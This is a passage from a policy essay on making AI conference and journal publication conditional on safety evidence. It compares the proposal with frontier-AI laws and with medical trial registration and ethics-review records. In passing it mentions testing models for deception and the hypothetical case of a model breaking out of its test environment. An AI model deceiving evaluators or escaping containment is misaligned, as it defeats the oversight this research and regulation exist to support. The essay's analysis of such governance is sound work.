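Navaie also ties an author's duties to the claims in a paper, but some of those duties begin well before the paper is written. Exploratory work needs little more than clear labelling of conjecture. Empirical claims meant to steer research need pre-registration or an analysis plan, along with a report of all results, including failures. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs an independent replication or a serious outside attempt to break it. Claims used to justify deployment must meet the whole code, unless there is a documented exception for hazardous information.

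Navaie's code has four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release, in which researchers announce what they are withholding and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. Vishwarupe and colleagues would narrow a claim if nobody could see the evidence for it, but a study can satisfy Navaie's disclosure rule while its evidence is still withheld. Until that evidence is released, the code's other requirements, mainly the one for independent checks, would have to limit the claim.

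Navaie would have a committee decide what to withhold. It would include at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, and it would assess who could misuse the material and how much harm that could do. The members would sign a public log and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. It seems odd to include the lead researcher, but anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee would then review it. To discourage superficial compliance, venues would audit a random sample of papers, and a lottery would pick some major safety claims for independent testing.

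Most of this is untried. Navaie applied the scoring scheme to eight well-known papers, and a second coder reached similar scores on three of them. Navaie acknowledges that this shows people can use the scheme, but not that it makes research more reliable. The code is also less strict about pre-registration than the mandatory rule that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams favour, because it accepts an analysis plan instead. Navaie's list of what venues should demand before accepting major safety claims contains replication materials, reports of adversarial testing and a register of uncertainties, but not pre-registration.

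### Governing claims and governing conduct

A rule about safety claims suits conferences because reviewers can check compliance by reading the paper. They can't watch a training run, but they can tell whether the authors have supplied the prompts used to support a safety claim. However, authors can avoid the rule by leaving safety out of the paper, even if they let an untested model use the internet freely for a month. Their company could still claim in its own system card that the model was safe to release.

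Vishwarupe and colleagues might not count this as a failure, since they say their proposal does not govern deployment or turn NeurIPS into a regulator. If authors drop a claim they can't support, the conference no longer publishes it under its name, which is a real gain if the claim was unfounded. But the claims rule does nothing about a model whose developer chooses not to discuss its safety, whereas medicine's registration rule can reach even trials that nobody submits to a journal.

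If reporting dangerous-capability tests triggers an inventory and a possible panel review, some authors who now include such results voluntarily might leave them out. The broader disclosure rule would reduce that temptation by requiring every frontier paper to list its safety tests.

The rule would indirectly influence how some research is done. Authors who expected to make a safety claim would need to keep their prompts and record the exact model version as they worked, and they might design a better test if they knew that experts would examine it. Their effort would depend on how much they needed the claim. A researcher whose whole paper argues that a new safeguard works would have to comply, but authors can usually cut a sentence on safety from a paper about making models more capable. The rule would therefore burden safety researchers most, and teams like the imaginary one with its new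 training method least.

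## The case against using journals and conferences as gatekeepers

People can worry about frontier AI and still think that conferences are the wrong bodies to police it. They can object that a safety condition would keep useful research from outsiders, burden the wrong researchers, encourage people to appear careful without being careful, and give volunteers a job that belongs to governments.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

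When researchers publish, outsiders can find flaws in the work and build defences against its misuse. This argument comes largely from computer security, where someone who finds a vulnerability in a program usually tells its maker, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details so that everyone can protect themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the same reasoning works for AI. A paper is of little use to attackers who would have learned its contents anyway. Defenders gain little if they lack the skill to use it, if no good defence exists, or if they can't get the defence to everyone who needs it. A software maker can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but many misuses of AI exploit people, and nobody can send a patch to everyone who might believe a faked phone call. They tentatively concluded that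 publication makes security worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. They left aside benefits other than security, and added that openness helps outsiders hold AI laboratories accountable.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives supporters of openness a better argument, although it concerns models that anyone can download, not papers. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar another way. Well-funded attackers may steal it or use a foreign equivalent, while the volunteers who maintain public software have to wait. Commey's mathematical model treats the wait as random, with a chance of e^(−*λt*) that a group is still waiting after *t* years, where 1/*λ* is its average wait. The baseline averages, which are assumed, not measured, are 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, the attackers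 would have a 39 per cent chance of still waiting and the defenders 50 per cent. Immediate release would therefore add more to the defenders' capability if both sides found the AI model equally useful, but amateur attackers with no other route would gain the most. Commey doesn't conclude that release is better, and each of the four release policies in the fuller version of the mathematical model is best under some assumptions.

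Openness also produces defences only if people work on them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that academic publishing in AI security rewards attacks more than defences, though it accepts that some areas may still need mostly attack research. Defensive work can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a tool for detecting weaknesses in software may also help criminals find them.

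However, these arguments concern whether to withhold dangerous knowledge, and a safety condition on publication doesn't withhold anything, because authors whose paper fails it can still post the paper online. Those who meet the condition would usually disclose more than they do now, such as their prompts, thresholds and exact model version. Accountability is a reason to favour such a rule, since outsiders can do little with a score alone. Openness is a reason to oppose the condition only to the extent that the condition leads people to abandon research or keep it private.

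Opponents could reply that criticism after publication would expose bad work without any papers being rejected. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want conferences to publish critical re-examinations of earlier papers, including researchers' critiques of their own. The criticised authors could take part in reviewing these critiques. A determined critic would probably catch errors that a reviewer with a checklist would miss. But the critic needs something to examine, and Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that their disclosure rule would leave fewer claims to refute later. A conference could sensibly adopt both the disclosure rule and a track for critiques.

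### The burden on universities and small groups

Rejection probably hurts a doctoral student more than a large company, and the student almost certainly can't afford to train a frontier model. A rule enforced by rejecting papers therefore puts the most pressure on people whose research is generally the least dangerous.

How much work the rule would create depends on the condition. Under the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues, most authors would only have to state that their paper makes no frontier safety claim. If that took five minutes per paper, the total for the 21,575 papers NeurIPS received in 2025 would be about 1,800 hours. Far fewer people would have to complete a full claim inventory, which would take several hours, but they would include academics who test small models for deception.

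Academics would find it much harder to write a safety case than to pre-register their tests. They control their own tests, but those who study a company's model through its public interface don't know how the company contains or monitors it, so they could not write a convincing safety case however long they spent on it.

One remedy is to exempt academic researchers. New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate, 2026), does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act appears to count only the computing that a developer itself uses or intends to use, so a student who adjusts a company's downloadable model would not take on the company's duties.

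A conference could similarly place the heavier duties on whoever trained the model. It would need to check whose model the paper concerns as well as where the authors work, or a company could avoid the rule by letting a university partner submit the paper. Exempting small groups is also risky, because three people with modest funds could remove the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model, and a threshold based on revenue would miss them. It seems reasonable to excuse small groups from the safety case but still ask them which dangerous capabilities they tested for and what precautions they took.

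### Less safety research, or a show of rigour

No conference can make a company publish its safety research. A rule on safety claims burdens papers about safeguards the most, so it gives managers a reason to keep that work internal. Other developers might then never learn of a method that would have made their models safer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers already combine public reports, redactions and private disclosure to trusted outsiders, so they would only have to adapt this practice to a conference's format. That is plausible for a company's main safety report, which has a team behind it, but less so for two employees who want to write up a side project and would have to persuade the legal department to let outsiders examine a model. The broader disclosure rule, which covers every paper on a frontier model, would reduce the problem.

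The other worry is that authors would learn to satisfy the rule without doing better research. Hullman (2026) makes this argument about automated peer review in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, but it applies just as well to safety conditions. Reviewers can't observe the quality of research directly, so they reward visible signs of it. Authors then put their effort into those signs and neglect work that is harder to see, such as developing a better theory or working out what a test measures. Hullman calls this "rigor signaling" in a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. A reader's comment on the post cites Klonsky's argument that badges for pre-registration have turned a useful tool into a goal in itself.

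Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't check whether apparent rigour is real. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, which found that only 14 per cent had a review that mentioned opening the pre-registered plan. The true share may be higher, since some reviewers may have read the plan without saying so. But if few reviewers compare the paper with the plan, a vague plan will pass review as easily as a precise one. Language models also make it easy to look rigorous. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that asking a model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave it.

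Hullman also objects that compulsory pre-registration penalises exploration. Machine learning researchers often build a test, see where models fail, and revise the test. An analysis they choose after seeing the data can be valid if they account for that choice properly. Exploration matters for safety too, because testers may discover a danger while trying something unplanned.

This objection is a good reason to treat reassuring and alarming results differently. If researchers report that a model showed no dangerous ability, readers need to know how hard the researchers looked and whether they moved the threshold afterwards, so a registered plan is valuable. If a model breaks out of its test environment, the record of the incident is worrying even if nobody registered the test. A venue could require pre-registration for reassuring results and accept alarming ones as exploratory.

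Hullman accepts some checks, such as reviewers confirming that a paper's citations are real and that its authors have supplied the code and data behind the results. But Hullman opposes treating signs like pre-registration as proof of good science without explaining what they indicate. Anyone who proposes such a filter should state what it is meant to reveal, which decision it should inform, how reviewers might misread it and how authors might adapt.

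A registration rule can meet this standard if its only purpose is to limit selective reporting. But reviewers might wrongly assume that a registered test must be a good one, and authors might adapt by rehearsing tests in secret before registering them. In an example based on psychology studies, Hullman found that statistical significance and successful replication both helped identify results with a strong signal relative to the noise, but neither helped identify results that had the direction of the effect right. A registry entry could similarly help readers judge selective reporting without helping them judge whether a model is dangerous.

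### What the law now requires

Reviewers see only what authors send them. Conferences have no power to enter a laboratory, question its staff or demand its records. Their volunteer reviewers are also already overloaded. Hullman reports that submissions to ACL, a conference on language processing, rose from about 10,000 in one cycle to more than 17,000 in the next. The journal TMLR used to receive 500 papers in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19. Opponents would rather leave safety to governments, which can pass laws and impose fines. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

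The broadest law is the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act as adopted allowed the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, the EU rules cover more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

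The United States has no equivalent federal law. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release, according to CSIS. Several states have gone further by passing their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

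According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the New York and California laws share a core requirement that developers publish a framework for managing risk and report safety incidents to the state. The text from the New York State Senate requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they set danger thresholds, limit risks, secure their models and oversee the models' use inside the company. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

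The table compares these laws with the two main kinds of venue rule.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Access to evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Before release and afterwards | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
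| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | By release; most incidents within 15 days | Public summaries and confidential reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | By release; most incidents within 72 hours | Public summaries and confidential reports to the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
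| Venue rule on registration | A paper on a frontier model | Before testing | A registry entry, partly sealed if necessary | Rejection |
| Venue rule on safety claims | A safety claim or dangerous-capability test in a paper | At submission | Readers or a confidential panel see the test materials | Revision, a weaker claim or rejection |

The laws apply to a company because of what it builds, whether or not its researchers write papers. Suppose the imaginary team that trained a model to stay on task for many hours worked for a company that met New York's thresholds. The company would need a framework for managing risks from internal use, but a conference would learn of the model only if the team submitted a paper about it. The opponents are right that law is the better tool for controlling how companies develop and use models.

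In some respects, though, the laws are weaker than they look. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is no more than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined. The New York act gives the state summaries and incident reports, but no express right to test models itself. Independent testing is optional in California and New York, according to CSIS, and compulsory in Illinois. New York has founded a university centre that will evaluate advanced systems and help to review companies' frameworks, as 張 (2026) reports in *紐約AI監管開第一槍*, a Chinese-language news article. The centre's influence will depend on how much access the companies give it.

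### What a venue rule could still add

A conference could demand more detail than these state laws do. A summary can satisfy New York's law without including the prompts or scoring rules that an outsider would need to repeat a test. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, if they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public-records law. A conference rule on safety claims would let other researchers see more of the evidence, at least for the results that companies choose to submit.

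Gatekeeping by conferences would also hold companies' claims to a higher standard than the New York State Senate text does. That text forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The wording isn't limited to official filings, so it probably covers conference papers, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could honestly report, based on a small, badly designed test, that its model is safe, and a conference could still refuse to publish the claim.

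Pre-registration would add less because New York's law already provides some of the same protection. A large developer has to publish how it defines its danger thresholds, and if it materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to move a threshold quietly after a bad result. But a registered plan would also set the prompts, the number of attempts and the analysis for a particular test in advance, which the framework doesn't have to specify.

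Venues can also reach people these laws don't cover. The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, while a conference can apply the same condition to authors from Beijing, Paris or a university in Albany. A venue rule would also stay in place when American politics changed. CSIS describes a federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws, and White House proposals for a national law that would override them.

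Conferences may contribute most by improving the tests that the law relies on. Article 55 refers to protocols that reflect the state of the art, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say that the EU's AI Office treats peer-reviewed research as input when it develops standards. If reviewers accept tests that nobody can repeat, regulators may rely on them too. Stricter evidence requirements at NeurIPS could therefore influence model testing even at companies that never submit a paper there.

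## How far medical researchers have obeyed conditions of publication

A journal or conference rule can add to the law only if authors follow it. Medical editors have required trial registration for two decades, long enough to see how well they have enforced it. Most authors now give a registration number, but fewer register before the trial starts, and some report different outcomes from the ones they registered. It is much harder to tell whether the rule has changed how researchers run trials or what they find.

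The most recent broad check is *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, by Nelson, Tse and colleagues. They sampled 434 articles that reported the main results of clinical trials and entered the PubMed database between July and September 2024. Of these, 359 (82.7 per cent) gave a registration number from a recognised registry. The team compared 100 of those 359 articles with their registry entries. In 23 cases, the researchers had registered the trial after it had begun. The 100 articles reported 135 primary (main) outcomes, of which 25 (18.5 per cent) disagreed with the registry.

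The closer check left out papers with no registration number, so the 23 per cent figure understates non-compliance across the whole sample. If the 100 papers checked were typical of those with a number, only about 64 per cent of all the sampled papers both gave a number and had registered in time. Because the subset is small, the true share of late registrations among papers with a number could be between about 16 and 32 per cent. Nelson and colleagues thought their results differed little from those of ten years earlier.

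### Giving a registration number

In *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues examined 10,500 papers published in 2,105 journals in 2018. They found that 71.2 per cent gave a valid trial registration number. The share was 95.5 per cent in ICMJE's own member journals, 76.5 per cent in journals that said they followed its recommendations, and 66 per cent in other journals. This fits Van der Weyden's impression that the member journals had almost stopped receiving unregistered trials. The requirement is easy to enforce because an editor can quickly see whether a manuscript contains a number.

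But a registration number proves little by itself. Al-Durra and colleagues found no registry record for 109 of the numbers they collected. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a journal's investigation of a heart-device paper that carried the registration number of the wrong trial. An AI conference that only asked authors for a registry link could expect high compliance but learn almost nothing from it.

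### Registering before the first patient

Far fewer researchers register on time. Among the 7,218 trials for which Al-Durra and colleagues had usable dates, 41.7 per cent were registered by the day the first patient enrolled. The figure was 61.3 per cent for trials published in ICMJE member journals and 41.4 per cent for those in journals that only said they followed the ICMJE's recommendations.

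Some of these delays were trivial. About 19 per cent of the late registrations came within three weeks of the trial's start, which US law allows. In other cases, researchers seem to have registered only because they wanted to publish. *When are clinical trials registered?* looked at 108 trials in BMC journals and found that 33 were registered in advance and 72 late. Researchers registered 66 of the late trials before they submitted the paper.

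Al-Durra's team call this "selective registration bias", and point out that 85.2 per cent of trials registered within a year of submission were registered late. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trial registered less than a year before submission can be on time only if the whole study is finished within that year. The worry is still serious, because if researchers wait to register until they have something worth publishing, the registry will omit the failed trials it was originally meant to expose.

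Compliance was highest where an outside body took part. In the EU's trial register, a researcher begins each entry and a national regulator completes and authorises it. Of 87 trials there, 81 (93 per cent) had registered in advance. Only a small minority of European trials used that register, so their researchers may have been unusually careful. At the other extreme, 15.2 per cent of trials in oral health registered on time, and none of them appeared in an ICMJE member journal. The rule seems to have had little effect in a field where no leading journal applied it.

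### Reporting the registered outcome

A team that registers its trial on time can still switch outcomes. Suppose it registers deaths as the primary outcome of a heart-drug trial, finds no difference in deaths, and then presents a fall in blood pressure as the main result. A reader who doesn't check the registry will think the trial succeeded.

Of the 25 mismatched outcomes that Nelson and colleagues found, 13 did not appear in the registry, and researchers had registered another 7 as secondary outcomes. This doesn't prove that anyone was cheating, because researchers sometimes have a good reason to change an outcome, and some fill in the form carelessly.

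*Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) examined 152 trials that ICMJE journals published in the first two and a half years of the registration rule. When first registering, researchers left the primary outcome out of its proper field for 59 trials (38.8 per cent), though they mentioned it elsewhere in the entry for 48 of these. Before publication, researchers changed the registered primary outcome in 21 trials, adding new primary outcomes in 20 of them.

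Researchers who registered before recruiting patients made major changes to their entries far more often (20 of 31 trials) than those who registered late (11 of 118). The early entries also had more gaps to fill. But a researcher who registers near the end of a trial already knows roughly what the paper will contain, so the entry is likely to match it. Agreement between a paper and its registry entry is therefore reassuring only if the researchers registered before the trial began. An AI registry would need to keep every version of an entry, as ClinicalTrials.gov does, and reviewers would need to check the version from before testing began.

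### Whether results changed

If registration stops researchers from choosing their best result afterwards, fewer trials should report success once registration becomes normal. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a pattern like this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the primary outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 later trials (8 per cent). All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had registered before publication.

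The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome at the end of the trial, about half of the trials might have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin decline to say that registration caused the change, because they could rule out only some of the other explanations. The later trials did not test treatments against tougher alternatives, since 64 per cent used a placebo, compared with 60 per cent of the earlier trials. Journals' preference for positive results was also an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show extra benefit. The institute had also become more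 involved in designing trials, and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

The dates in the study's tables are another reason for caution. Thirteen of the 25 later trials were published in 2004 or earlier, before the journals' rule took effect. Twelve had received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their investigators may well have registered after the work began. At best, the study is evidence that declaring outcomes in public makes a difference, and it provides hardly any evidence about the effect of threatening to reject papers.

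The effect of the editors' rule on trial results remains unproven. Disappointing results are common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 mega-trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Across published trials as a whole, there is little evidence that registered trials report positive findings less often than unregistered ones.

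### Organs from executed prisoners

Some medical journals have also tried to refuse research because of how people carried it out. Such a condition is closer to a rule about containing a dangerous AI model than trial registration is, because registration requires researchers to file information. In the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Caplan, Rockman and Turka condemned China's use of organs from executed prisoners and announced that the journal would not consider papers on human transplants unless the authors gave evidence that the donor had consented.

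Rogers, Robertson and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources*, reviewed 445 studies of Chinese transplant patients, covering 85,477 transplants. More than 90 per cent of the papers did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 99 per cent did not report that donors had consented. Journals had therefore accepted hundreds of papers without getting an answer to the most important ethical question about them, although these omissions don't establish where any particular organ came from.

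The team called for mass retraction but did not contact the journals. By October 2025, journals had retracted only 44 of the 445 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 others still carried warnings that editors had attached in 2019 or 2020. Rogers thought a recent rise in retractions might be due to a campaign group volunteer who had emailed all 173 journals.

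Enforcement was slow in the case of one hospital in Guangzhou. In 2019 *PLOS ONE* asked some of the hospital's surgeons about their donors. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2019), they replied that most organs transplanted at their centre between 2004 and 2008 had come from executed prisoners. *Transplant International* had published a paper in 2015 on transplants at the same hospital between 2006 and 2010. Its policy now bars research that used prisoners' organs, but it withdrew the paper only in July 2026, after somebody alerted it to *PLOS ONE*'s 2019 review. *Retraction* (2026) records that neither the authors nor the hospital answered repeated requests for information.

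Journals could not rely much on authors' assurances either. Another *PLOS ONE* paper stated that no organs came from executed prisoners and that an ethics committee had approved the study. When the journal asked for proof of the approval, the authors sent none, according to *Retraction* (2019). A paper in *Molecular Oncology* reported approval from two hospitals and consent from the patients, but gave no information about the donors. The journal's notice, *RETRACTION* (2026), adds that all the transplants took place before China had a voluntary donation programme.

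In each case the evidence was in a hospital, and the journal could get it only if the authors cooperated. A conference that wanted to know how a company had contained a model during training would have the same problem. *Transplant International* eventually dealt with the problem by treating the lack of verification as enough to justify retraction. A conference could put the burden of proof on authors in the same way, but it should do so before it accepts the paper, when they still have a reason to reply.

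### Why breaches persist

Editors at *The BMJ*, a founding member of ICMJE, keep a list of submitted trials that seem to have been registered late or not at all. Two studies followed these trials after submission. One of them, *Characteristics and publication fate of unregistered and retrospectively registered clinical trials* (Loder, Loder and Cook, 2018), traced 70 papers that the journal had rejected for this reason by the end of 2015. By September 2017, 67 had been published, almost all in other journals, and only two disclosed the late or missing registration.

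*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) found similar results among 176 improperly registered trials from 2019 to 2021. Half of the late registrations came more than 193 days after the first patient enrolled. Journals later published 155 of the 176 trials, and 96 of these appeared in journals that claimed to follow ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the 155 published papers (15 per cent) acknowledged the breach.

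Both studies started from trials that editors had caught, so they can't show how common breaches are, but they do show that authors can usually publish elsewhere after one journal rejects their paper. The authors mostly lose prestige and time. None of the papers in the earlier study appeared in a journal with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) than *The BMJ*. In the later study, the median paper came out 12 months after its authors first sent it to *The BMJ*.

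Many journals don't check whether researchers have met their conditions. Al-Durra and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of editors whose journals had endorsed ICMJE's policy, which found that only 18 per cent compared submissions with the registry. ICMJE has no system for finding out whether journals follow its recommendations. It used to publish a list of journals that claimed to, but stopped in April 2025 over concerns about the list's accuracy.

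Asking authors whether they complied is a poor substitute for checking. From 2021 *The BMJ* asked authors an optional question about whether their trial had been registered in advance. Of the 72 who answered after registering late, 60 wrongly said yes. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some misunderstood the question or relied on the 21-day grace period in US law. Others may have feared rejection. Loder and colleagues also found several papers that *The BMJ* had rejected and another journal then published with a different date of enrolment. One paper no longer gave a registration number and called the study an "implementation-effectiveness study" instead of a trial.

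Editors also accept excuses. In the 2014 survey, 67 per cent said they would consider a trial that was registered late. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has said that registration has little bearing on a study's quality and that editors should decide for themselves. Many of the explanations that authors gave *The BMJ* sound like ordinary confusion. In one team, two people each thought the other had registered the trial. Another group did not know what "retrospective" meant, but said that "it surely does not apply to us". Several authors believed that approval from an ethics committee was the same as registration.

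*The BMJ* itself published a late-registered trial whose authors explained that their first attempt to register had failed because of an incorrect email address. Such an exception can be fair if readers are told about it. ICMJE asks authors to explain late registration in the paper and editors to explain why they allowed it. Al-Durra and colleagues examined 286 late-registered trials in ICMJE member journals and found that eight included an explanation from the authors and none included one from the editors. A strict journal also risks losing papers to rivals, which will probably publish whatever it rejects.

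Blanco and colleagues propose that authors print the date they registered, the date the first patient enrolled and a link to the registry entry at the end of the abstract. Editors, not peer reviewers, would check them. An AI conference could ask for the dates of registration and of the first test, though it would usually have to take the authors' word for the test date.

### What a half-obeyed rule can still deliver

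Multiplying three of Nelson and colleagues' figures suggests that roughly 50 per cent of papers do everything the editors wanted. About 83 per cent gave a registration number, 77 per cent of those had registered in time, and about 79 per cent of the outcomes clearly matched the registry. The true figure could be higher if the same papers tend to fail on several counts, or if some of the papers without a number had registered.

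The benefit also depends on which teams disobey. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials, 50 succeed and 50 fail, and without a rule readers would hear only of the successes. Under the rule, 60 teams register at the start and the other 40 register only if their trial succeeds. If success is equally common in both groups, the registry will list all 50 successes and 30 of the 50 failures. Readers can then find most of the failures that would have stayed hidden, but the treatments will still look better than they are. If teams with doubtful treatments are more likely to wait for their results before registering, the rule will achieve less.

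Industry-funded medical researchers do not seem to be the worst offenders, although they have the most obvious financial motive to hide failures. Only 7 of the 123 improperly registered trials that Loder and colleagues examined had any industry funding, and Nelson's team found no substantive difference between industry and other trials. But drug companies often have a legal duty to register trials, in addition to the journals' requirement. The American state laws on frontier AI don't require developers to register individual tests, so a conference could not rely on the law in the same way.

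Registering a trial late can't expose a switched outcome, but it still lets other researchers find the trial. If the paper gives the dates the trial began and was registered, readers can also give the result less weight. A conference that was unwilling to reject papers for breaking a rule could therefore still get part of the rule's benefit by making breaches visible.

This reasoning works for rules meant to improve evidence, because each honest registration makes the published record a little more reliable whatever other teams do. It applies much less well to rules meant to prevent accidents, because even if half of all developers contained their models properly to meet a conference's requirement, the other half could still cause a disaster.

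## What AI conferences and journals have already required

AI conferences have been setting rules for research for less time than medical journals have, and most of their rules concern what authors write about their work. In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to discuss the possible harms of their research. It has since added ethics reviewers, a code of ethics and a compulsory checklist, but it has rarely rejected a paper on ethical grounds. ICML and NeurIPS did reject papers on a large scale in 2026, but for breaking rules about AI-written text.

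### Impact statements

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on the work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted 185 (10 per cent) as opting out, for instance by writing only "Not applicable". NeurIPS had allowed this for very theoretical or general work, so these opt-outs did not break the rule. The team found 74 statements ambiguous and treated 45 of them as opt-outs, so the share could reasonably be anywhere from 7 to 11 per cent.

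The opt-out rate varied widely by subject, from 1 per cent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning to a quarter for theory papers. It was slightly lower for papers written entirely by company researchers than for purely academic ones (7 per cent against 11), but there were only 122 company papers.

Most statements were short, with a median length of 138 words across all papers. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, was 4,337 words. Authors tended to say more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues link this to incentives, because authors had reason to play down the harms and little reason to think deeply about them. Some authors did use the section to examine ethical problems thoroughly.

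NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. The next year's chairs said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in discussing it. The experiment suggests that a conference can get most authors to write a paragraph about harm the first time it asks. A rule requiring safety evidence would have to specify much more precisely what authors must provide, or many would probably submit the same kind of paragraph.

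### Ethics review

NeurIPS also tried out ethics review in 2020. Its advisers looked at only 13 papers. The program chairs rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes.

The NeurIPS ethics review became larger and gentler in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes its purpose as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers to examine them. The chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. They conditionally accepted eight others, all of which eventually got in. One more paper was rejected from a separate track for datasets, partly for ethical reasons.

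A low number of rejections doesn't prove that the process failed, since authors may have fixed the problems. Some improved their papers, according to Bengio and colleagues, and authors replied to 31 per cent of the ethics reviews. NeurIPS accepted only 16 per cent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 per cent of all submissions, but this is poor evidence that ethical concerns lowered the acceptance rate, since some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

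Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. As part of a wider experiment, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The chairs later searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Relying on ordinary reviewers to notice risky papers would probably make a safety condition just as inconsistent. It would be safer to make every author declare whether the condition applies, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for safety claims.

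False alarms were common too. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers that year without choosing a category of concern. Someone had to check them all by hand, and 103 had no apparent ethical problem. In the datasets track, the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 papers and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four. Participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could get a technically sound paper rejected. The ethics chairs preferred to establish norms and educate authors rather than impose penalties.

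Luccioni and colleagues also say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, a conference that had rejected almost no papers on ethical grounds influenced how large organisations approve projects before any paper is written. This is encouraging for supporters of safety conditions, but Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS process themselves, and they do not say whether the internal reviews stopped or changed any research.

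In 2023, reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.77 per cent) for ethical concerns, according to NeurIPS (2023), which gave no number for rejections. The share of datasets papers flagged fell from 25 per cent in 2022 to 11 per cent in 2023. That fall would be smaller if the 2022 chairs' count of 81 flagged datasets papers was right, rather than the 112 that the 2023 chairs gave for the same year. The chairs took the general decline in flagging as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers could equally have become less inclined to flag papers, and the figures can't show which explanation is right. The review form listed eight kinds of concern, such as privacy, discrimination and legal compliance, but had no separate category for dangerous capabilities or for containing a model during research.

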